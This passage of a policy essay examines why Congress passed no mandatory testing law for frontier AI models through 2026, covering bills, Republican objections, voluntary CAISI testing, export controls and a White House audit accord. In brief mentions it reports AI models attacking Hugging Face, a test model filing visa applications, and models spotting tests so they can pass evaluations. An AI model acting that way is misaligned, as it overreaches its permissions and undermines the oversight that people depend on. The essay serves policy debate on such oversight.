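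He did better with narrower changes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that several of his amendments passed, including one against federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess it for unequal effects. Critics thought he was trying to undo protections in Biden's order, according to IT Brew (2024). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that several of his other amendments failed. Other senators' amendments were mostly replacement texts by the bills' own sponsors, such as a Cantwell–Young version of the Future of AI Innovation Act.

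Cruz argued that the catastrophic dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that Congress would be handicapping American companies in a race with China. He wanted any legislation to be "incremental and targeted". OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act that week, which its sponsors could cite as evidence that the bill was moderate. Cruz saw the endorsements more as a reason for suspicion, because he thought AI companies were exaggerating the danger of their products to invite regulation. A senior Republican aide told Axios that the Biden administration's approach showed signs of capture by Big Tech. That objection has some force against a licensing system, which can keep small rivals out of a market, but less against voluntary standards.

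### Why none of the bills reached the floor

The committee marked up the bills just before the August recess in an election year. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) predicted floor action from September. But the Senate met for less than three weeks that month before members left to campaign. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) had said in August that the bills were unlikely to pass on their own, and that Schumer probably meant to attach them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year.

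The committee was also slow to report the bills formally, which is normally required before a bill joins the calendar from which the majority leader picks business. Cantwell reported the Future of AI Innovation Act on 18 December, nearly five months after the committee's vote, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The Thune–Klobuchar bill followed the same timetable, and senators went home three days later. The delay was probably more a symptom of the bills' stalling than a cause, since Schumer could have sought unanimous consent without a committee report or put the text into another bill. If he had planned a separate vote in the autumn, Cantwell would have had good reason to move faster.

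### The lame-duck session

In November 2024, Republicans won the presidency and a 53–47 Senate majority, and kept the House. In January 2025, Thune became majority leader and Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats kept enough seats to filibuster but lost control of which bills came to a vote in the Senate.

Before the election, Republicans who disliked the AI bills had some reason to bargain, because a Democratic victory might have produced stricter ones. Afterwards, they could get a better deal by waiting a few weeks. During those weeks Democrats still controlled the Senate floor and Biden could still sign a bill, but passing one required Republican votes in both chambers.

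Schumer said that he and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans backed out after the election. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican senators, including Cruz, who objected to putting several AI measures into must-pass bills. Cruz said he saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Young, the Republican co-sponsor of one of the bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act, replied that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection to it", and said he would happily rename it.

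Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, and the evidence for the agreement with Johnson is Schumer's own account. His claim about Cruz is easier to believe because, by custom, the negotiators who write the final defence bill consult the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee before adding a provision in that committee's area. As the senior Republican on Commerce, Cruz could therefore obstruct these bills even before he became chairman.

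Schumer and his allies had increasingly called the defence bill the best route for AI legislation. Congress passed it on 18 December, instructing defence agencies to run AI pilot programmes. Mintz (2024) found no substantial regulation in it and expected its AI provisions to be the only ones Congress would pass.

The other possibility was a bill to fund the government. Leaders of both parties negotiated a first version that included several technology measures. One was Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would make platforms remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. Musk and Trump attacked the deal, and Republicans wrote a shorter version without the technology measures, as Axios reported in *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024). The House rejected that version, and the one that became law also left them out. Since Cruz could not keep his own bill in the package,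 a mandate he opposed seems unlikely to have survived.

The House task force on AI published its report in the same week. Its 24 members, half from each party, made 89 recommendations. They favoured small steps and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. They did not propose a licensing agency or compulsory tests for frontier models in 2024, though Obernolte, their chairman, would co-sponsor a bill in 2026 to make audits mandatory.

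### The Romney group's bill

On 19 December, with two weeks left in the Congress, Romney and his three colleagues introduced their plan as a bill, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted a mandate, called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems.

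The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have given a new office in the Commerce Department a year to design a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would first have set a baseline for how far a person could get towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The test would then have measured how much the model added. Developers would have run the test themselves and sent in the results.

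The office could have reviewed the results and the model's safeguards for up to 90 days, and banned a release if the remaining risk was too high. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. To reassure industry, the sponsors limited the test to those five kinds of threat and promised a "presumption of approval", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

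Romney, who was about to retire, offered the bill as "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed on 3 January.

### Could a mandate have passed?

Schumer controlled the Senate floor for all of 2023 and 2024 and never brought an evaluation mandate to a vote. That counts against any explanation that rests on Republican control alone. Defenders of such an explanation can reply that Republicans held the House and that the Democrats' 51 Senate seats left Schumer nine votes short of ending a filibuster. Democrats lost the House in the November 2022 election, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so they no longer held both chambers by the time interest in AI had grown.

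The reply explains why a mandate would have had trouble becoming law, but it explains less well why nobody voted on one. Senate leaders often call votes they expect to lose, and in 2024 Schumer did so on contraception and fertility treatment to put Republicans on the record. On AI he insisted on working with both parties, and a vote designed to embarrass Republicans would have ended that cooperation.

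The same divided Congress also passed a demanding technology law. In March 2024 the House voted 352–65 to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it, eight days after members introduced the bill, and Biden signed a version in April as part of a foreign aid package. On 30 July, the day before the Commerce markup, the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that would have given online platforms a legal duty to protect children. House leaders never put that bill to a vote. So regulation of technology companies could get past the Senate's 60-vote threshold and still stall in the House.

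Both bills had a finished text that members of both parties had agreed to defend, which supporters of a mandate lacked in 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley had only a framework, the working group had only made a request to committees, and Romney's group took eight months to turn its plan into a bill. For nearly the whole Congress, Schumer had no bill before him that required tests of frontier models. The closest bill, Thune–Klobuchar, regulated something else.

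The lost-chance view is therefore right about the timing but overstates what Congress could have passed. If Schumer had found floor time in September, Congress might have passed a law that made the AI Safety Institute permanent and began to set standards for outside evaluators. Cruz could have refused unanimous consent and made the Senate spend days on it, but industry supported the main bill and a Republican had co-written it. Later sponsors of a mandate would have had an agency and test methods to build on. Requiring evaluations would still have taken another bill, and more agreement than either party had reached.

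Young said in December 2024 that he would reintroduce the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2025. A bill with the same official title appeared in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate referred it to Cruz's committee.

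## The case against a mandate made by the White House and Republican leaders

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, AI developers already had a federal duty to report their safety tests. President Biden had created it by executive order, and Trump repealed it on his first day. Since then Trump, his officials and Republican leaders in Congress have resisted a new mandate. The case against one rests on four arguments:

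- It would slow American companies down and cost the country its lead over China.
- It would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over small ones.
- The government can already deal with dangerous AI under existing criminal and regulatory law.
- Methods for testing models are too immature to write into law.

Republican leaders use the China argument most. Outside sceptics make the argument about testing methods more often than politicians do, although the White House's AI plan lends it some support.

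### How the position took hold in 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. According to the order's text on govinfo, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user might. These included tests of whether a model could help someone obtain a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself.

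The order neither required the government to test these models before release nor gave it the power to block them. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

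Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. If Congress had made this requirement law in 2023 or 2024, he would have needed both chambers to vote to remove it.

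Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered that policy, according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

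At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He added near the end that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). AP's *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that Europe and China signed a summit document supporting "responsible" AI, but the United States did not.

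In Congress, Ted Cruz made the fullest case against a mandate at a Senate Commerce hearing on 8 May 2025. He said Biden's order had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, and he rejected even voluntary guidance as "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He held up Congress's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as a model and Europe as a warning. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he told the hearing that the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed almost all of the difference to technology and shale energy.

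That comparison is weak evidence about testing AI. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for prices, and it opened long before the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The proposals Cruz attacked would have tested AI for discrimination, while the main bills of 2025 and 2026 concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that standards would help American companies move faster, and blamed Cruz for holding up the committee's AI bills in the last lame-duck session. But the industry witnesses were closer to Cruz's position. Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency two years earlier, joined executives from Microsoft and two other companies in pressing for minimal regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

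The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA database of AI policies, 2025). The plan still supported evaluation. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and that federal agencies build and update the tests. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons.

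In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on these evaluations first among the parts that excited his institute. The House Science Committee (2026) listed advancing AI evaluations as a point on which the plan agreed with the House's 2024 bipartisan task force. By August 2026, agencies had responded to the plan with measures including model evaluations and new standards, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

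By mid-2025 the White House and supporters of a mandate agreed that the government should test frontier models, but they disagreed about whether a company could refuse. The plan did favour compulsion in one neighbouring field, biosecurity. It recommended requiring research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". However, it left cooperation by AI developers voluntary.

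The language about Biden's order grew harsher over the year. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, 2025).

### September 2026

Opposition to a mandate came under the most pressure in September 2026. Alarm had been growing in the weeks since OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Altman had pressed for minimal regulation at Cruz's hearing, but he and other industry leaders were now asking for more government oversight.

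Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts. He dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traced part of this to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had described the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

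If the danger is a hoax, a mandate has no purpose and the other arguments against it are unnecessary. But Trump's own administration had not treated the danger as a hoax. Its Action Plan had warned about weapons and cyberattacks, and in June 2026 Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing of new models.

House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, telling CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Two days later he said the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. He said companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and could slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a government halt to AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, a first step towards the voluntary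 accord that companies signed on 29 September.

### The lead over China

The strongest version of this argument concerns delay. If American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, a long government review before each release could use up much of the lead, and Washington cannot make Chinese companies wait too. CIO Dive reported that tech executives and some of Trump's advisers objected even to a proposal for voluntary reviews of up to 90 days because they thought that was too long.

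One reply is that China has compulsory rules of its own. Since August 2023, its measures on generative AI have required companies to conduct a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. About 300 services had completed the filing by the end of that year.

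Trump described China very differently in a post Solender linked to, claiming that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". A day earlier, China's minister of state security had warned in an article that AI endangered the country's security, according to RTL Today. He was mainly worried about foreign powers using AI, and he called it the main battleground of technological competition, so his article is also evidence that the race is real.

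Chinese companies have built strong models under these filing rules, which shows that a compulsory check before release need not ruin a country's AI industry. An American mandate could still be burdensome. The Chinese tests deal largely with political and other banned content, and a serious test of whether a model can help with weapons or escape control could take longer. The Chinese measures also do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

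Testing could also protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it, and the reports under Biden's order covered how companies guarded against such theft. The Action Plan gave another reason to test, arguing that because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

The strength of the China argument depends on the bill. It has considerable force against the Romney group's 2024 proposal, which could have delayed a release by 90 days, and against the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. It is much weaker against the July FRONTIER Act, because a company could keep developing and releasing models during the annual audits. Johnson's version of the argument, which is about a halt to AI development, does not apply to either kind of bill, because a company required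 to test a model could still build it.

### Large companies and small ones

Vance said in Paris that when large established companies ask for safety regulation, governments should consider whether it is "for the benefit of the incumbent". He cited the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which he said left smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines.

Research on the GDPR supports part of his point. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that after the law took effect, websites dropped many of the outside technology companies that handled their visitors' data. The smaller companies lost more ground than Google, the largest, so the market became more concentrated.

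The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a defence of "permissionless innovation", which means that people may release new products without first asking a regulator, and the law deals with any harm afterwards. On this view, a mandate does harm beyond its cost. Once a company needs approval, officials have more reason to refuse it than to grant it, because the public will blame them for a disaster but will never know about a useful product they blocked.

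The main reply is that a mandate for frontier models would cover very few companies. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the size thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act would exempt all but the biggest AI developers from audits. Start-ups and university laboratories would be far below those thresholds. Because the mandate would impose costs on incumbents and exempt their small rivals, it would be unlikely to protect the incumbents from competition.

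This reply works well for the FRONTIER Act but less well for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets a computing threshold without considering the developer's size. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would cover more small developers over time. The bill would also cover free open-source models, whose developers may have no revenue to pay for compliance.

Trump's remarks in September are hard to reconcile with Vance's. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A law cannot both protect the leading companies from competition and bankrupt them. The two men could both be right only if the companies expect weak enforcement, in which case the remedy might be a stronger law. The companies' requests are a poor guide anyway, since Altman changed his position twice in three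 years.

### Whether existing powers are enough

Trump wrote on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" This claim has some basis. Using AI to break into a computer or defraud a bank is already a crime, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the June order told prosecutors to prioritize such cases under the laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that deceives the public about its product's safety. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology.

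These powers leave two gaps. Criminal law mostly punishes people after they have done harm, and prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. That suits cases where a criminal misuses a model, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the main federal hacking law covers intentional or knowing access, and OpenAI did not order its models to break in.

None of these laws gives the government a general right to test a frontier model before its release, and this gap matters more for a mandate than the other one. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the June order expressly ruled out creating any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and that regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress.

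The administration had also weakened some of the powers Trump was relying on. His repeal of Executive Order 14110 ended a reporting requirement based on an existing law. The Action Plan recommended reviewing the FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". A president could probably learn a good deal about frontier models under existing law, as Biden had begun to do, but the next president could end the effort in a day, as Trump did. This argument has the least support of the four.

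### Whether testing methods are good enough

The Action Plan conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It therefore called for research on measurement and for regulators to explore using evaluations "over time". Sceptics of a mandate go further and doubt that Congress should require tests nobody can fully trust.

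Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the best independent versions of this case in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argued that whether a model is safe depends on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so testing the model alone will not show whether it is dangerous. They preferred to put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters, but thought testing by outsiders could give early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

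Testing has also become harder as models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become better at telling a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous. The public might trust it more than if nobody had tested it, because it would seem to have the government's approval.

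Supporters of a mandate can answer that none of the main bills would write a particular test into law, so the Energy Department or the licensed verifiers could change their methods as the science improved. Compulsory access might also speed up that science, because testers would see every frontier model, not only those whose developers agreed to cooperate.

The objection that tests are unreliable is weaker against a law that requires testing without setting a pass mark, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, because even an unreliable test gives officials information they would otherwise lack. It is stronger against a law that lets officials block a release, because a mistaken result could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. The administration is poorly placed to raise this objection, since it directs CAISI to test models for national security risks with the same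 imperfect methods. If results from voluntary tests are useful, results from mandatory tests should be at least as useful.

### Republicans who disagree

Not all Republicans shared Trump's view in September 2026. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina senator, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Companies would then tell Congress what they needed to ensure that anyone who broke the rules faced a consequence. "We could codify some of them," he told Roll Call.

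Tillis and Johnson both wanted companies to go first, but Tillis expected a law to follow. His plan would give Congress rules that companies had already tried, which might answer the objection that evaluation methods are immature. It would also let the companies choose the starting point and the pace, and it had no deadline. A company that disliked the rules could delay them by not agreeing.

Other Republicans had gone further. Josh Hawley wanted compulsory testing by the Energy Department, and Jay Obernolte had co-written the FRONTIER Act. John Thune was still working with Amy Klobuchar and Cruz on a bill that he considered the "right approach". Thune and Cruz, the two Republicans with the most control over AI bills in the Senate, therefore wanted a law, though a lighter one than most Democrats did.

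The dissent had little effect on the party's agenda that month. Senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at the Republicans' weekly policy lunch on 15 September. Rick Scott of Florida seemed to doubt Congress more than the idea of a law. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), he listed Congress's failures on election security and the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

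### How a president and a Speaker stop a bill without a vote

Congress has never sent Trump an evaluation mandate to veto, but the possibility of a veto is enough to discourage members. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. After the 2024 election, that required at least 75 Republicans in the House and 20 in the Senate, even with every Democrat in favour. Few Republicans would want to defy a president of their own party for a bill that was likely to fail anyway.

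A Speaker can more simply leave the bill off the schedule. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins found that House majority leaders very rarely allow a vote on a bill that most of their own party opposes. Without a vote, members don't have to choose publicly between the president and voters who want AI regulated. Johnson largely deferred to the White House on AI, according to ABC News. He signalled in mid-September that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after the election, Solender reported.

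Opposition from the White House and Republican leaders also discourages legislators from working on the bill before it reaches a vote. A committee chair has little reason to spend weeks on a markup if the Speaker will ignore the result, and a senator has less reason to make concessions on a text the House will not take up. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters that he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". He cited limited time and other priorities, which are common reasons to set a bill aside, but leaders often find time for a bill the president requests.

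A majority can sometimes overcome opposition from both Trump and Johnson. In November 2025 four Republicans joined all the House Democrats in signing a discharge petition to force a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump and Johnson had resisted. Once a vote was certain, Trump dropped his opposition and the House passed the bill 427–1. But that bill had a single, simple purpose and united Democratic support, while in September 2026 Democrats were still divided over the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws.

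Trump and Johnson's opposition is therefore a strong explanation for the lack of a vote in 2025 and 2026, at least in the House. It cannot explain why Congress passed no mandate in 2023 and 2024, even though Biden's administration asked it to legislate on AI after he signed Executive Order 14110.

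## The view that voluntary testing and executive power took the law's place

While Republican leaders kept a mandate off the floor, the executive branch was examining frontier models. Government testers had worked with developers under voluntary agreements since 2024, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw models from the market. On this view, these measures made legislation seem less urgent. Congress has time for few new laws, and members who worry about AI may turn to other problems if the executive branch seems to be handling this one. Members who oppose a mandate can point to the testing when voters ask what the government is doing.

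| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Who can enforce it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI (from August 2024) | Give government testers access to major models | Nobody; companies may refuse | The existence of the agreements and some test results |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 and the August framework | Offer the government up to 30 days' access before release | Nobody; companies may refuse | The order, but not the framework |
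| Export-control action of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals off its newest models | The Commerce Department, with civil and criminal penalties | The action, but not a settled account of the danger behind it |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nobody; Trump called it "morally binding" | The two-page text and its later deadlines |

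### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. The administration also pledged to pursue bipartisan legislation in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and did not offer the companies' promises as a substitute for a law.

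The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. That autumn and winter, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. The institute's staff could tell a company their findings but could not delay a model's release.

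In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. He wanted it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks and to be the industry's main contact in government. The testing continued, and by June 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers, focused on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

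Voluntary testing therefore survived a change of president, while Biden's mandatory reporting rule did not. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voluntary testing was safer from repeal, although it survived because the new administration chose to keep it. A company can also still decline to sign an agreement or withhold a particular model.

### Mythos and the June order

The administration's tone changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to talk of balancing innovation and safety. Some considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that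 Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill she was negotiating with Representative Jay Obernolte.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but held off because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

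Under the order, agencies first develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. These partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The threshold depends on cyber ability, so the order could miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

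Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. On 4 August they presented a framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The Information found in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

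Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the talks. Companies were to submit nearly finished models, which a mix of officials would review in high-security environments. Even the developer's own staff would have limited access during the review. This would address a weakness of many earlier proposals, because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. But the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

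People who otherwise disagree about regulation complained about the secrecy. ARI objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" developing. Trahan wanted oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and considered the framework a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act.

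### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered foreign nationals in the country as well as those abroad. In practice, Bullock writes, Anthropic had to end public access. It withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

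This is the best evidence that the executive branch can achieve part of what a mandate would without Congress. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, a heavier maximum penalty than any in the Romney group's bill. The department also did not have to wait for a verifier's referral, which the FRONTIER Act would require.

Bullock drew the opposite conclusion, that a statute was urgent because the government needed time to hire experts and write rules before the next emergency. He took no firm position on whether the action was wise, because accounts of the vulnerability behind it differed. He objected that the danger seemed to catch officials by surprise, and that they responded with powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". He also argued that the legal basis was questionable and that Anthropic had no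 due process. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have turned CAISI into a regulator outside NIST, with $100 million a year, but Bullock opposed the draft as written because it overrode too many state laws.

His case is stronger on testing than on speed. Export controls let officials restrict a model once they know it is dangerous, but they are a poor way to find out whether it is. A restriction on foreign users also lets a developer keep using the model internally with American staff. Still, the June action probably made a mandate seem less necessary to anyone worried mainly about a single dangerous release, because the government had just shown that it could stop one.

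### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September came closer to the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Amazon did not, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. A committee of independent board members would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

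A law could require much the same. It would differ from the accord in what happens if a company does a poor job or stops, because the administration announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" and asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The FRONTIER Act would address it by licensing verifiers, which the accord does not do.

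In October a new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In its first action, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the group told companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The group warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

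The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract.

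The accord can be read as a replacement for a law or as a first draft of one. Its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". If the audits work, Congress could copy a system that companies already use, and those companies would find it hard to call the same duties unworkable. But the text sets no date or test for codifying the steps, and Trump remained opposed to new rules.

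### Whether lawmakers waited because of these measures

The most direct evidence comes from House Speaker Mike Johnson. When reporters asked him about legislation after the White House meeting on 29 September, he did not commit to any bill or describe one he would like. Instead, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, and promised that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

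But Johnson did not say that the accord made a law unnecessary, and he gave other reasons for not having one. Duball reports that he said new technology and "elusive" consensus had made the proposals in the House's 2024 AI report obsolete. He had also signalled in mid-September, two weeks before anyone signed the accord, that the House would not act before its long recess. He seems to have already made his decision when the accord gave him a better way to defend it.

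Of the lawmakers, Thom Tillis came closest to wanting to wait for the voluntary system to develop. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem, described the meeting as "getting the process started" and suggested a certificate for companies like those for quality management. But earlier that month he had said that Congress could codify some of the industry's own rules, so he seems to have wanted voluntary rules to come first more than he opposed a mandate.

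Ted Cruz gave different reasons when he blocked a Democratic testing bill on the day of the accord. He objected to the power it would give the Commerce Department and to its failure to address state laws. Roll Call's account does not mention him citing existing tests. The same day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release in *The Washington Post*. Hawley and Trahan both knew about the voluntary arrangements and still wanted a law.

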